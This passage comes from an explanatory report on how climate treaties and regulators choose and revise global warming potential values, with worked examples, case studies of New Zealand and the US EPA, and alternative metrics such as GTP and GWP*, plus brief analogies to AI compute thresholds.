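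Decision 5/CMA.3, adopted in Glasgow in November 2021, clarified which of the fifth report's values the Parties had meant. That report gives four values for methane, from 28 to 36. The Parties chose the main list but excluded its separate value for fossil methane, so all methane counts at 28. Without this clarification, two countries with identical methane leaks could both have followed paragraph 37 and reported emissions from those leaks that differed by up to 29 per cent.

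These three decisions covered only reports under the Paris Agreement. Countries also report under the UNFCCC itself, where older values remained in force. SBSTA had twice postponed its talks on the subject, in 2016 and 2017, to wait for the Paris negotiators. Three sets of values therefore applied at once:

| Type of report | IPCC report | Methane | Nitrous oxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing countries, under the UNFCCC | 1995 | 21 | 310 |
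| Industrialised countries, under the UNFCCC | 2007 | 25 | 298 |
| All Parties, under the Paris Agreement | 2013 | 28 | 265 |

The UNFCCC's *Common metrics used to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence* (Decision 7/CP.27), adopted at Sharm el-Sheikh in November 2022, ended the split. It required all Parties to use the fifth report's main list, excluding the value for fossil methane, in their UNFCCC reporting by 31 December 2024. A Party may add totals in another metric as supplementary information if it names the values and the IPCC report they came from. The deadline applied only to reports, so a country could meet it and keep its target in the 1995 values.

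### Which values the targets use

By September 2024, 65 per cent of Parties had specified the metrics used for their targets, according to the UNFCCC synthesis. All of them used 100-year GWPs, and a few also gave figures in a different metric.

| Values in the NDC | Share of Parties that named their values | Approximate share of all Parties |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 report | 47% | 31% |
| 2007 report | 26% | 17% |
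| 1995 report | 25% | 16% |
| Not stated | – | 35% |

The shares are calculated by Party. The European Union and its 27 member states submit one joint NDC that counts as 28 Parties, more than a fifth of those that named their values. If the shares were calculated by document, the older values would probably account for more of the total.

The third of Parties that named no values are a harder problem than those that used old ones, because a reader can convert a target written in the 1995 values but not one written in unknown values. Before AI companies rely on each other to publish their own conversion ratios, as Dean and Larsen propose, they might consider how many governments left out their values when the guidance only encouraged them to include such details.

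Parties have probably become clearer since then about which global warming potential values their targets use. The UNFCCC counted 127 new NDCs from 154 Parties between January 2024 and August 2026, and the secretariat reported that in the first batch of these, more Parties specified their values than before.

### A target in old values

Take an invented country that emitted 72.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, 1 million tonnes of methane and 20,000 tonnes of nitrous oxide in 2005. In its second NDC it promised to cut its total by 30 per cent between 2005 and 2035, and it calculated everything in the 1995 values:

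72.8 + (1 × 21) + (0.02 × 310) = 100.0 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent

Its target for 2035 is therefore 70.0 million tonnes. Suppose that in 2035 it emits 45 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, 0.9 million tonnes of methane and 18,000 tonnes of nitrous oxide. Its reports have to use the 2013 values, so whether it meets the target depends on what it does with the 2005 figure.

| | Both years in 1995 values | Only 2035 in 2013 values | Both years in 2013 values |
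|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 total | 100.0 | 100.0 | 106.1 |
| Target for 2035 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 74.3 |
| Emissions in 2035 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Change since 2005 | −30.5% | −25.0% | −29.3% |
| Result | Met by 0.5 | Missed by 5.0 | Missed by 0.7 |

The middle column shows the mistake that the consistency rule is meant to prevent, which is recalculating only one year. To avoid it, the country must recalculate its 2005 emissions gas by gas, apply the 30 per cent cut to the new total, and explain the change in its transparency report, the progress report that Parties submit every two years.

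The calculation in the third column follows the rules, but it shows the country narrowly missing its target instead of narrowly meeting it. The country cut its carbon dioxide by 38 per cent and its methane by only 10 per cent, and the 2013 values give more weight to methane. This mix effect is only 1.2 percentage points, but it is enough to change the outcome because the country was within half a point of its target. Governments that plan to just meet a target will often be that close.

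A country that had promised "70 million tonnes in 2035", with no percentage or base year, would find its target harder to convert to the 2013 values, because the result depends on which gases make up the 70 million tonnes. With the 2005 mix, the target becomes 74.3 million tonnes and the country misses it. With the actual 2035 mix, it becomes 75.5 million and the country meets it. Using the actual mix always gives the same result as the old values on whether the target is met, because it scales the target and the emissions by the same factor. The fairest choice is probably the mix the government assumed when it set the target, if it published one. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have the same problem, since anyone restating it in a new unit has to assume some mix of number formats.

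### Comparing countries

Suppose a neighbouring country also promises to emit 70 million tonnes in 2035, but in the 2013 values. In common values, the first country has allowed itself about 6 to 8 per cent more emissions than its neighbour, although the two targets look equal. To see this, a reader has to find out which values each country used, obtain its emissions by gas, and convert both targets to one set of values. Using the same set for both targets matters much more than which set the reader picks.

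The UNFCCC secretariat converts every Party's target to common values when it adds up the world's targets. The UNFCCC's *Technical document* describes the method for the 2025 synthesis. The secretariat started from the values each Party had indicated, from the 1995, 2007 or 2013 IPCC report, and converted the totals using the Party's past emissions of each gas. It took the emissions data mainly from official submissions and filled gaps from scientific databases. The document notes that some Parties did not specify their values and some gave no breakdown by gas, which made the conversion difficult.

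Using past emissions is a sensible way to fill the gap, but it assumes that the target year will have a similar mix of gases. For the invented country with its 70 million tonnes, this assumption makes a difference of up to 1.3 million tonnes, or nearly 2 per cent of the target. Other uncertainties are larger. The 2024 synthesis put world emissions in 2030 at 51.5 billion tonnes, with a range of 48.3 to 54.7 billion that depends mostly on whether poorer countries get the support they set as a condition for part of their targets.

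The secretariat has also changed its own common unit. Its first synthesis of 2021 added up the targets in the 2007 values (UNFCCC, 2021). Its second, which covered NDCs received by 30 July, used the IPCC's new 2021 values (UNFCCC, 2021), and the secretariat still used them in 2025. So governments report in the 2013 values, many of their targets are in the 1995 or 2007 values, and the secretariat adds up the targets in the 2021 values. Nothing prevents this, because paragraph 37 applies to the Parties' reports and not to the secretariat's analysis. Because the values differ, nobody can check the global figure by adding up the national ones as published.

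For some Parties, other revisions matter more than revisions to GWP values. Of the Parties that had submitted new or updated NDCs by 2024, 84 per cent had updated the basis of their targets, including base years and business-as-usual forecasts. These updates greatly changed the emissions that some Parties' targets implied for 2025 and 2030, even where the target itself stayed the same.

### Why the 2021 values are not in force

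The IPCC published its latest values in August 2021. Under paragraph 37, they can't take effect until the Parties to the Paris Agreement agree on them, and the Parties have not done so. At Glasgow, three months after publication, the Parties confirmed the 2013 values instead. The same decision adopted the common electronic tables for reporting, which gave them a practical reason not to change the values. For developing countries still reporting in the 1995 values, moving to the 2013 values was already a big change.

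Governments did disagree in 2022, though apparently not about the choice between 2013 and 2021. SBSTA's draft of 14 June, the UNFCCC's *Common metrics to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence of greenhouse gases* (2022), was entirely in square brackets. Within it, the sentence adopting the 2013 list had no brackets of its own. The phrases with their own brackets concerned three other matters:

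- whether any later decision had to use 100-year GWPs from a subsequent IPCC report
- whether countries had to start using the 2013 values by 31 December 2024
- whether the text should name industrialised and developing countries as separate groups that both had to switch

The Parties could not agree in June and returned to the subject in November. They kept the deadline and replaced the two groups with "all Parties". They dropped the phrase about later decisions, so under the UNFCCC they remain free to adopt another metric or time horizon next time. They also added a paragraph on when to review the values.

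Dropping the phrase left a mismatch between the two treaties. Under paragraph 37, the Parties to the Paris Agreement can move only to 100-year GWPs from a later IPCC report, unless they rewrite the paragraph. If the UNFCCC's members chose something else, countries could again have to report in two sets of values. This seems unlikely, because the November conclusions stress that the requirements under both treaties should be consistent and synchronised.

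The wait has caused little inaccuracy so far. Moving from the 2013 to the 2021 values would raise nitrous oxide's value by 3 per cent and lower methane's by 3.6 per cent, if the Parties again used the non-fossil value for all methane. For the invented country, with both years restated, the cut since 2005 would rise from 29.3 to 29.5 per cent. HFC-23's value would rise by 18 per cent, but most countries emit little of it. The treatment of fossil methane would matter more than the update for a country with many leaking gas wells, because the 2021 fossil value of 29.8 is 6 per cent above the 28 it uses now.

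### The review in 2027 and 2028

SBSTA will take up the subject again at its 66th session in 2027. That year, the Parties to the Paris Agreement are also due to start reviewing the accounting guidance in decision 4/CMA.1, aiming for a decision in 2028. Under decision 7/CP.27, governments must consider the need to update the global warming potential values by 2028, at the same time as they review the reporting rules that contain paragraph 37.

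This duty is weaker than a deadline for new values, because governments could consider the need, find none and still comply. The 2013 values stay in force until governments adopt something else, so any country can keep them by blocking consensus. SBSTA abandoned its review of the values for a third Kyoto period, which gives some reason to expect delay.

The timing of the seventh IPCC report could complicate the choice of GWPs in 2028. In January 2024 governments agreed that the IPCC should finish the report's synthesis by late 2029. As of late 2025 they had not agreed when the volume on physical science, which would contain the new GWPs, should come out. If it appears after the 2028 meeting, governments will have to choose between the 2013 and 2021 values with newer ones perhaps a year away, and some will probably argue for waiting.

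At the COP31 climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, governments argued about a broader version of the same problem, which was whether to add guidance that would make national targets quantifiable and comparable. According to *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions* (Chatterjee, 2026), a Third World Network report, the European Union, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and others wanted the guidance, as did the small island states and the least developed countries. China, speaking for a group of developing countries, saw no need for it, and India and the African and Arab groups stressed that each country determines its own target. By 19 November the negotiators had not agreed on a text and were leaving the next step to the conference's presidency.

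A common set of GWPs for targets would be a small part of such guidance and, in substance, one of the less contentious. The two sides disagree on the principle, because a rule on how to write targets would limit the discretion the treaty leaves to each state.

Stiell (2026), the UN climate chief, reported in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* that the conference's overall "cover" decision also failed. In a draft of that decision, the UNFCCC (2026) counted 167 Parties with new NDCs and 140 with a first transparency report. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026, using the 2013 global warming potentials.

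The 2028 review matters most for targets that fall due in 2030, the single target year for 87 per cent of Parties. In 2022 governments allowed about two years between choosing the values and requiring them. If they chose new values in late 2028 and allowed the same interval, those values would apply from the end of 2030. Because countries report emissions about two years after they occur, most would first report their 2030 emissions in 2032. Many governments would then have tracked a target in the 2013 values for a decade and would have to restate it in the new values for the final count.

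## New Zealand and the United States, with national figures restated in new values

New Zealand set its current 2030 target in late 2021 and has since published more than one figure for that target in tonnes. Its cattle and sheep emit so much methane that, in the UNFCCC's 2004 test, the 2001 values changed its total more than any other industrialised country's. Each later change in methane's value has changed the total again. New Zealand also has a separate target for methane from farming and waste, which requires no exchange rate. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept companies' reports as filed and published its own converted totals beside them.

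### The 2030 target

*New Zealand's first Nationally Determined Contribution* (New Zealand Government, 2021) commits the country to net emissions in 2030 that are 50 per cent below its gross emissions in 2005. Gross emissions leave out forests and land use, while net emissions subtract the carbon dioxide that forests absorb. The government manages the target as a budget for the whole decade, starting from its 2020 target, and on that basis the cut is 41 per cent. It provisionally put the budget for 2021 to 2030 at 571 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

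New Zealand's commitment is the percentage, so the tonnes change when the government revises its estimates of past emissions. The government took the figure of 571 million tonnes from its latest inventory, which UNFCCC rules then required to use the 2007 values. Climate Action Tracker's *New Zealand*, an assessment by researchers who rate national targets, gives 595 million tonnes in the 2013 values and attributes the figure to the environment ministry in 2022, though it misstates the period as 2022 to 2035. The Ministry for the Environment's *Nationally Determined Contribution* page now gives 579 million.

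The change in GWPs can explain most of the increase from 571 to 595. According to the inventory that outside experts reviewed in 2007, New Zealand emitted about 1.21 million tonnes of methane and 34,000 tonnes of nitrous oxide in 1990. Raising methane's GWP from 25 to 28 adds 3.6 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, and lowering nitrous oxide's from 298 to 265 removes 1.1 million, so the total rises by 2.5 million. The table compares this with the budget. The rows for 1990 and 2004 are calculated from that older inventory and cover the three main gases. The row for 2004, the year before the target's base year, is approximate.

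| Million tonnes of CO2 equivalent | 2007 values | 2013 values | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 1990 | 65.8 | 68.4 | +3.8% |
| Emissions in 2004 | 79.1 | 81.6 | +3% |
| Budget for 2021 to 2030 | 571 | 595 | +4.2% |

A budget calculated from past emissions should therefore rise by 3 to 4 per cent, or 18 to 22 million tonnes. The remaining few million tonnes presumably come from corrections to the inventory.

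The effort required of New Zealand hardly changed. Its budget rose by 24 million tonnes, and the 2013 values add about 25 million tonnes to its counted emissions over the decade if its methane and nitrous oxide emissions stay near those older levels.

The later figure of 579 million is harder to interpret. If it is also in the 2013 values, which New Zealand's reports now have to use, inventory corrections have reversed about two-thirds of the increase. The lower figure makes the target harder to meet only if those corrections did not also lower the emissions that count against it.

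Anyone outside government who wants to convert such figures to the new values needs them split by gas. The economist Bertram (2022), in *Two charts for ESR panel discussion, with the data*, converted numbers from a 2021 Cabinet paper by multiplying methane by 1.12, nitrous oxide by 0.8892 and hydrofluorocarbons by 0.947.

New Zealand's choice of which emissions to count affects its target far more than the GWPs do. Climate Action Tracker objects that the target compares net emissions in 2030 with gross emissions in 2005. Using net emissions for both years, its *Climate Target Update Tracker* puts the promised cut at 22 per cent, less than half the headline figure.

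### The domestic emissions budgets

New Zealand also limits its emissions under its own law, the Climate Change Response Act 2002. The Climate Change Commission, a public advisory body, recommends a total for each period of four or five years, and the Minister of Climate Change decides. In the New Zealand Gazette's *Emissions Budgets* (2022), the minister, James Shaw, set the first three on 16 May 2022:

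- 290 million tonnes for 2022 to 2025, or 72.5 million a year
- 305 million for 2026 to 2030, or 61 million a year
- 240 million for 2031 to 2035, or 48 million a year

These budgets appear to have been in the 2013 values from the start. The Ministry for the Environment used those values in *Aotearoa New Zealand’s first emissions reduction plan Technical information annex*, which accompanies the plan for meeting the budgets. In the 2007 values, the three budgets would be roughly 280, 292 and 227 million tonnes, again assuming that the two farm gases stay near their older levels.

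A bigger jump came before the minister's decision, between the Climate Change Commission's draft advice and its final report, *Ināia tonu nei* (2021). In *Climate Change* (2021), the political blog No Right Turn accused the Commission of loosening the budgets by moving their starting point from 2018 emissions to a 2019 figure that was 5.7 million tonnes, or 8 per cent, higher. The Commission attributed the higher budgets mainly to increased estimates of past emissions in the national inventory.

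The new GWPs could not have produced most of that jump. Even if the draft had been entirely in the 2007 values and the final report in the 2013 values, the switch would explain only about 2.5 of the 5.7 million tonnes. How to judge the rest depends on why the figure rose. If researchers found that New Zealand had been emitting more all along, raising the budget keeps the effort the same, and leaving it alone would have made it stricter by accident. But if emissions really grew between 2018 and 2019, a budget that starts from the later year rewards the growth. The blog treats the whole increase as real growth, which contradicts the Commission's explanation.

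Inventories have continued to change, but the budgets have not yet been reset. In November 2024 the Climate Change Commission recommended revising all three to keep them "ambitious and achievable", according to its *Executive summary* (2024). The government put off its decision until 31 December 2027, according to *Government resets 2050 biogenic methane target* from the RMLA, an association of resource management lawyers. The Commission is updating its recommendations and must deliver them by 31 March 2027, according to its *Advice on emissions budgets*.

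The first budget period ended in December 2025, so the government could decide whether to reset that budget as late as two years after the last emissions it covers. The Ministry for the Environment's *Our greenhouse gas emissions reductions targets* still gives the first two budgets as 290 and 305 million tonnes. A late reset would let the minister choose a new limit knowing roughly whether the country had met the old one.

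### A methane target with no exchange rate

Since 2019 New Zealand has also had a target for biogenic methane, which comes from living or recently living matter, mostly in livestock and landfills. The country has to cut these emissions to 10 per cent below the 2017 level by 2030, and further by 2050. Its 2050 target for long-lived gases is net zero. New Zealand split the target because methane is short-lived.

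GWPs have no effect on a target of this kind. If a country emitted 1,000 tonnes of methane in 2017 and 900 tonnes in 2030, it has cut methane by 10 per cent, whether both numbers are multiplied by 21, 25 or 28. Better estimates of how much methane a cow emits can still change the measured cut if they change the figures for the two years unequally. GWPs do affect the emissions budgets and the 2030 target under the Paris Agreement, because these add all the gases together.

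This loses the flexibility of a single basket. Politicians, rather than a GWP table, determine how the effort is divided between farmers and everyone else, and New Zealand's politicians have recently changed that division.

New Zealand's 2019 law required a cut in methane of 24 to 47 per cent from the 2017 level by 2050. The *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025*, in force since 17 December 2025, lowered the required cut to 14 to 24 per cent. For every 100 tonnes emitted in 2017, the country may now emit 76 to 86 tonnes in 2050, up from 53 to 76. The *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Bill* also provided for a further review of the target in 2040.

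The change began with the coalition agreement between the National and ACT parties. In line with it, the ministry appointed a panel of New Zealand and foreign scientists to work out a target consistent with "no additional warming" from a 2017 base year, according to the New Zealand Government's response to the Commission. Under this principle, methane has to fall only enough to cause no more warming than it did in 2017. Agriculture minister Todd McClay argued that the new target gives farmers and exporters certainty and protects productivity and trade, according to Inside Government's *New ‘sensible’ methane target set*.

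The Climate Change Commission had advised strengthening the target. Its *Commission delivers first review of the 2050 target* (2024) argued that the world was off course for limiting warming to 1.5°C, that climate impacts were arriving sooner and more severely than expected, and that other countries were already doing more. *Government Weakens Methane Target*, a critical press release on Scoop, says the government's own panel found a 14 per cent cut inconsistent with the 1.5°C goal. It also warns that the change could breach trade agreements with the European Union and the United Kingdom, and notes that 119 of 120 members of Parliament backed the original target.

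Both sides cite trade as a reason, and neither claim is easy to check in advance. The underlying disagreement is about what a country with a large herd is obliged to do, which better measurements of methane would not settle. A modest cut is enough if the country only has to stop adding to warming, but 14 per cent is low if it should also reduce the warming it already causes where it can.

Because New Zealand's target is for methane alone, the public could see that Parliament was easing it. Under a combined target, a government could have sought the same relief by pressing for a lower global warming potential for methane, and few voters would have followed the argument.

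The 2030 methane target stayed at 10 per cent, and New Zealand is not on track to meet it. The government acknowledged in January 2026 that meeting it would take wider use of technology on farms or lower production, according to Argus Media's *New Zealand off track for 2030 methane emissions target* (2026). The coalition has dropped its predecessor's plan to tax farm methane. Its projections still show the country meeting the first two emissions budgets, so a combined total can be on track even when the methane within it is behind schedule.

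### The US reporting programme

In the United States, large emitters and fuel suppliers report to the EPA each year under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which began with 2010 emissions. About 8,200 large emitters must report, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). For many facilities, the reporting threshold is 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year.

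The EPA's greenhouse gas reporting programme started with the 1995 values for the main gases. *2013 Revisions to the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule* (2013) moved it to the 2007 values, beginning with reports on 2013 emissions. Some companies wanted the agency to wait a few months for the IPCC's 2013 report. The agency replied that the gain in accuracy would not justify using different values from those in the national inventory that the United States sends to the UNFCCC.

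That left the reports for 2010 to 2012 in old values. The EPA suggested that companies could resubmit them or that it could recalculate the totals itself. No commenter supported resubmission, and many opposed both options. They argued that they had calculated their figures in good faith and that changing published totals would damage confidence in the database.

The agency chose to recalculate, but left every certified report as the company had filed it. It published the new totals separately, labelled as its own analysis. Companies could see their converted figures beforehand, but the agency held no formal consultation on them. The conversion had no legal effect on earlier years, so a facility that would have crossed the threshold in 2011 under the new values did not have to file a report for that year.

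The agency could recalculate past totals because facilities report the mass of each gas. When it proposed the programme in 2009, it explained that recording the type and quantity of gas would allow this. A landfill that reported 2,000 tonnes of methane for 2011 had an old total of 42,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Anyone can recalculate that as 50,000 tonnes with the 2007 values or 56,000 with the 2013 values. If facilities had reported only totals, the agency would have had to guess the mix at any plant that emits several gases.

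Some commenters raised the better objection that the new GWPs were only one of the changes. The EPA also proposed to let landfills assume that soil bacteria destroy up to 35 per cent of the methane passing through the cover, instead of 10 per cent. A landfill with 2,000 tonnes of methane rising into its cover would report emissions of 1,800 tonnes under the old assumption and 1,300 under the new one. If the agency updated only the GWPs in the figures for earlier years, the landfill's emissions would seem to have fallen by 28 per cent even if nothing at the site had changed.

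The agency correctly answered that the reported quantities of each gas would stay the same and only the GWPs used to weight them would change. The gap between the two published totals for 2011 is therefore due entirely to the GWPs. But keeping the reported quantities doesn't give a consistent trend if methods also change. National inventories apply the latest methods and values to every year, which gives a consistent trend but doesn't show the effect of the GWPs separately. A regulator could publish both the trend and the effect of the GWPs if it kept the quantities of each gas and recorded each change of method separately.

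### Thresholds and limits in tonnes

The EPA estimated that the 2007 values raised reported totals by 79 million tonnes, or 1.1 per cent. This includes 4.8 million tonnes from about 184 facilities that would have to report for the first time, mainly oil and gas sites and landfills. These facilities emit about 26,000 tonnes each on average, just over the reporting threshold. The agency estimated their costs at 2.2 million dollars in the first year and 1.3 million a year after that.

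A threshold has no base year, so nothing offsets the effect of a higher global warming potential. At methane's old value of 21, a facility that emitted only methane reached the threshold of 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent with about 1,190 tonnes of the gas. At 25 it takes 1,000 tonnes, and at 28 about 893, so the threshold became stricter for methane although it stayed at 25,000 tonnes.

Owners of closed landfills complained about this, since their sites could fall under the programme years after taking in their last waste. The EPA exempted landfills that had closed before 2013, had never reported and generated less than 1,190 tonnes of methane in each year from 2010 to 2013. That figure is the old threshold in tonnes of methane, so it in effect kept the old exchange rate for these sites.

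The same table of GWPs applied to air pollution permits. The EPA gave the example of a plant that could emit 90,000 tons a year of CO2 equivalent, all of it methane. Under the new value this became about 107,000 tons, above the 100,000 at which the plant needed an operating permit. The agency suggested that companies that accept a limit to stay below such thresholds might write the limit as a mass of each gas. Such a limit, like New Zealand's methane target, doesn't change when the IPCC publishes a new report.

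Gases with no GWP generally counted as zero in the totals. In 2013 the EPA proposed values for 26 fluorinated gases that the IPCC's 2007 report had left out, but dropped the proposal after companies objected that some of the values lacked peer review. It added values for such gases starting with the following reporting year and recalculated the earlier totals again, according to EPA's *What are the global warming potentials (GWPs) used in publication* (2014).

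The programme moved to the 2013 values more than a decade after the IPCC published them. Under EPA's *Revisions of Global Warming Potential Values for the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2024), existing reporters first used them for 2024 emissions, in reports due in May 2025. This time some facilities could eventually leave the programme, because nitrous oxide's value fell. For a plant that emits 90 tonnes of nitrous oxide a year, the reported total drops from 26,820 tonnes of CO2 equivalent to 23,850.

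The programme may not last much longer. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting permanently for 46 source categories (*Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). It also proposed to suspend reporting for most of the oil and gas industry until 2034, according to its later rule on the deadline. The agency has since postponed the reports on 2025 emissions from March to October 2026, and then to 10 March 2027. It issued the second extension in an interim rule of 8 October while it continues to reassess the programme (EPA, 2026).

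The 2024 reports were the first to use the 2013 values. If the agency adopts the proposal unchanged, they will also be the last reports for most categories. The gas-by-gas records for 2010 to 2024 could still be converted to any future set of values, but there would be no newer figures to compare them with.

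## Proposals to replace global warming potential with another measure

These revisions updated the values for gases but kept the 100-year GWP as the measure. Some scientists want to change the measure itself. At a workshop that IPCC experts held for the Parties in June 2023, one participant doubted that changing the measure would be so complicated, since countries had already moved from the 1995 values to later ones. According to the UNFCCC's account, the experts answered that a new measure would affect the climate outcome much more than new values had, and that governments would have to rethink how they set their targets.

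The same distinction applies to compute regulation. A regulator changes a value if it decides that an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one, but it changes the measure if it stops counting operations and limits the finished model's test scores instead.

### A 20-year horizon

The simplest proposal keeps the GWP formula but shortens the time horizon. The 2013 IPCC list that governments now use gives methane a value of 28 over 100 years and 84 over 20 years. Switching to the 20-year values would raise New Zealand's 1990 emissions of the three main gases from about 68 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent to about 136 million, and methane would make up three-quarters of the new total.

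Supporters of the shorter horizon argue that it reflects the warming of the next few decades, when governments hope to stop the rise in temperature. *Global temperature goals should determine the time horizons* (2021) proposes choosing the horizon to fit the temperature goal instead of keeping 100 years out of habit. It also reports that a tonne of methane can count for 4 to 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide, depending on the measure, although most estimates lie between 10 and 80.

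Economists also compare time horizons by how heavily each one discounts future damage. The IPCC experts told the workshop that the 100-year GWP fits a discount rate of 3 to 5 per cent a year, and the 20-year GWP a rate above 10 per cent. Damage in 20 years counts for 55 per cent of the same damage today at a 3 per cent rate, and 15 per cent at a 10 per cent rate. A government that used the 20-year value for methane but applied a 3 per cent rate to its flood defences would be inconsistent, though the experts stressed that this doesn't settle which rate is right.

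### Temperature in a target year

Global temperature change potential (GTP) compares how much warmer the planet is in one chosen year because of an emission:

GTP(x) = warming in year H from 1 kg of gas x ÷ warming in year H from 1 kg of carbon dioxide

GWP counts methane's strong early effect in full, whereas GTP measures only the warming at the end of the period. Most of methane's warming has faded after a century, so the 2013 list puts its GTP at 67 for 20 years, 14 for 50 years and only 4 for 100 years. With the 100-year value, the herd's 28,000 tonnes would become 4,000. GTP relates more directly to a temperature goal, but calculating it requires a climate model, which makes it more uncertain than GWP.

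With a fixed horizon, GTP would give methane emitted in 2030 and in 2049 the same value, although the later emission would do far more to raise a temperature peak in 2050. This is odd for a treaty that aims to hold warming below a limit. Dynamic GTP corrects the problem by shortening the horizon as the expected peak year approaches. In the experts' example, with a peak in 2070, the horizon is 40 years for emissions in 2030, 30 years for 2040 and 20 years for 2050. Methane's value would rise from 14 in 2020 to 67 by 2050.

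This measure best fits a policy of meeting a temperature limit at the lowest cost. It gives firms a reason to cut carbon dioxide first and to make sure that methane is low by the time of the peak. But it would be awkward to write into a treaty, because the value changes every year and depends on a forecast. On pathways to 1.5 °C the peak comes around 2050, so a tonne of methane emitted in 2030 would count as 67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If governments fell behind and scientists moved the expected peak to 2070, the horizon for 2030 would double to 40 years and methane would count for far less. Countries with high methane emissions would then get an easier target because the world had cut its emissions too slowly.

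### GWP*

The third proposal is based on how long each gas lasts in the atmosphere. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so the warming it causes depends on the total ever emitted, while methane soon breaks down, so its warming depends mainly on recent emissions. A herd that emits the same amount of methane every year eventually replaces only what is breaking down, and its contribution to warming nearly levels off, whereas a power station that emits the same amount of carbon dioxide every year keeps adding to warming.

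*A solution to the misrepresentations of CO2-equivalent emissions of short-lived climate pollutants* (Allen, Shine and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method called GWP*, which treats a lasting rise in the rate of methane emissions as equal to a single release of carbon dioxide. If a country permanently raises its methane emissions by one tonne a year, GWP* counts the increase as a one-off release of 28 × 100, or 2,800, tonnes of carbon dioxide, spread over 20 years.

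This first version gave a perfectly steady source a value of zero. That was too generous, because the oceans warm slowly and the planet goes on responding to past increases in methane for centuries. Cain, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Improved calculation of warming-equivalent emissions for short-lived climate pollutants*, added a small term for the current level of emissions. They chose its weight by fitting the formula to the warming that a simple climate model produced in three standard scenarios. Smith, Cain and Allen (2021), in *Further improvement of warming-equivalent emissions calculation*, then derived the terms from the heat each gas traps and scaled them up by 13 per cent. Their formula is:

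E*(t) = g × [(1 − s) × H × ΔE ÷ Δt + s × E(t)]

Here E(t) is this year's methane in ordinary CO2 equivalent, and ΔE is the change in it over the past Δt years, which is 20. H is 100 years, s is 0.25 and g is 1.13. The first term in the brackets counts the change in the rate and the second counts the level. With methane M in tonnes, and apart from rounding, this comes to:

E*(t) = 128 × M(t) − 120 × M(t − 20)

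A tonne of methane thus counts as 128 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the year of its release and as a removal of 120 tonnes twenty years later, when most of its effect has passed. The table applies all the measures to a herd that now emits about 1,000 tonnes of methane a year, under four possible emission histories. The results are in tonnes of CO2 equivalent for the current year.

| Methane 20 years ago and now | GWP, 100 years | GWP, 20 years | GTP, 100 years | GWP* |
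|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 1,000 | 28,000 | 84,000 | 4,000 | 128,000 |
| 1,000, then 1,000 | 28,000 | 84,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 1,000, then 950 | 26,600 | 79,800 | 3,800 | 1,600 |
| 1,000, then 900 | 25,200 | 75,600 | 3,600 | −4,800 |

Only GWP* depends on the herd's past emissions. It gives a figure of zero when methane emissions have fallen by 6.25 per cent over 20 years, or about 0.3 per cent a year. If emissions fall faster, the figure is negative, as if the herd's owner were removing carbon dioxide from the air, even when the herd still emits 900 tonnes of methane a year.

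For a new herd that emits a steady 1,000 tonnes of methane a year, the two main measures give similar totals over a century. Ordinary GWP gives 2.8 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and GWP* gives 3.2 million, most of it in the first 20 years. The two measures diverge when emissions fall.

GWP* has also been revised. For the shrinking herd in the last row, the 2018 version gives −14,000 tonnes, the 2019 version −4,200 and the 2021 version −4,800. A treaty that adopted a new measure would still need a rule for updating the measure's values.

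### The case for GWP*

Supporters of GWP* argue mainly that it tracks temperature more accurately. Cain, Lynch and colleagues added up past and projected methane emissions from 1900 to 2100 and compared the totals with the modelled warming. The running total rises and falls with the temperature under GWP*, but under the 100-year GWP it keeps rising even in scenarios where methane emissions decline and the warming from methane shrinks. Scientists can convert a total of carbon dioxide emissions fairly directly into degrees of warming, so a measure that allows the same for methane lets governments put both gases into one carbon budget.

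Cain, Shine and colleagues (2021), in *Comment on ‘Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics’*, estimate that the usual measure, the 100-year GWP, overstates the effect of a long-established methane source on temperature by a factor of four. They estimate that it understates the effect of a new source by the same factor for the first 20 years.

The IPCC experts described the disagreement as one between marginal and additional warming. Marginal warming is the difference in temperature between emitting a tonne of a gas and not emitting it, and it is positive for every greenhouse gas. Additional warming is the change in temperature since some starting date. The two are almost the same for carbon dioxide but differ greatly for methane, because a country that slowly cuts its methane emissions adds nothing to today's warming but keeps the planet hotter than it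 would be if the emissions stopped. Methane has caused about 0.5 °C of warming so far, and that warming will persist as long as emissions fall by only 0.3 per cent a year.

### The fairness objection

A measure that compares a country's emissions with its own past emissions treats the past level as a free baseline. Rogelj and Schleussner (2019), in *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, call this grandfathering, or letting past polluters keep their share. They calculated several countries' methane emissions per person in 2015 using both measures, with the 2018 version of GWP*. The last column of the table converts their results to the 2021 formula by working out each country's emissions 20 years earlier.

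| Tonnes of CO2 equivalent per person, methane only | GWP, 100 years | GWP*, 2018 formula | GWP*, 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8.3 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Russia | 6.5 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| Australia | 4.8 | −2.2 | −0.5 |
| Ireland | 3.2 | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| United States | 2.3 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| Brazil | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| China | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| India | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Australia is responsible for four times as much methane per person as China, yet under GWP* Australia's methane counts as a small credit and China's as a debt. GWP* favours rich countries whose herds or gas fields grew long ago over countries whose emissions are still growing, often from a low base. The 2021 formula reduces this effect considerably, especially for New Zealand, but doesn't reverse it.

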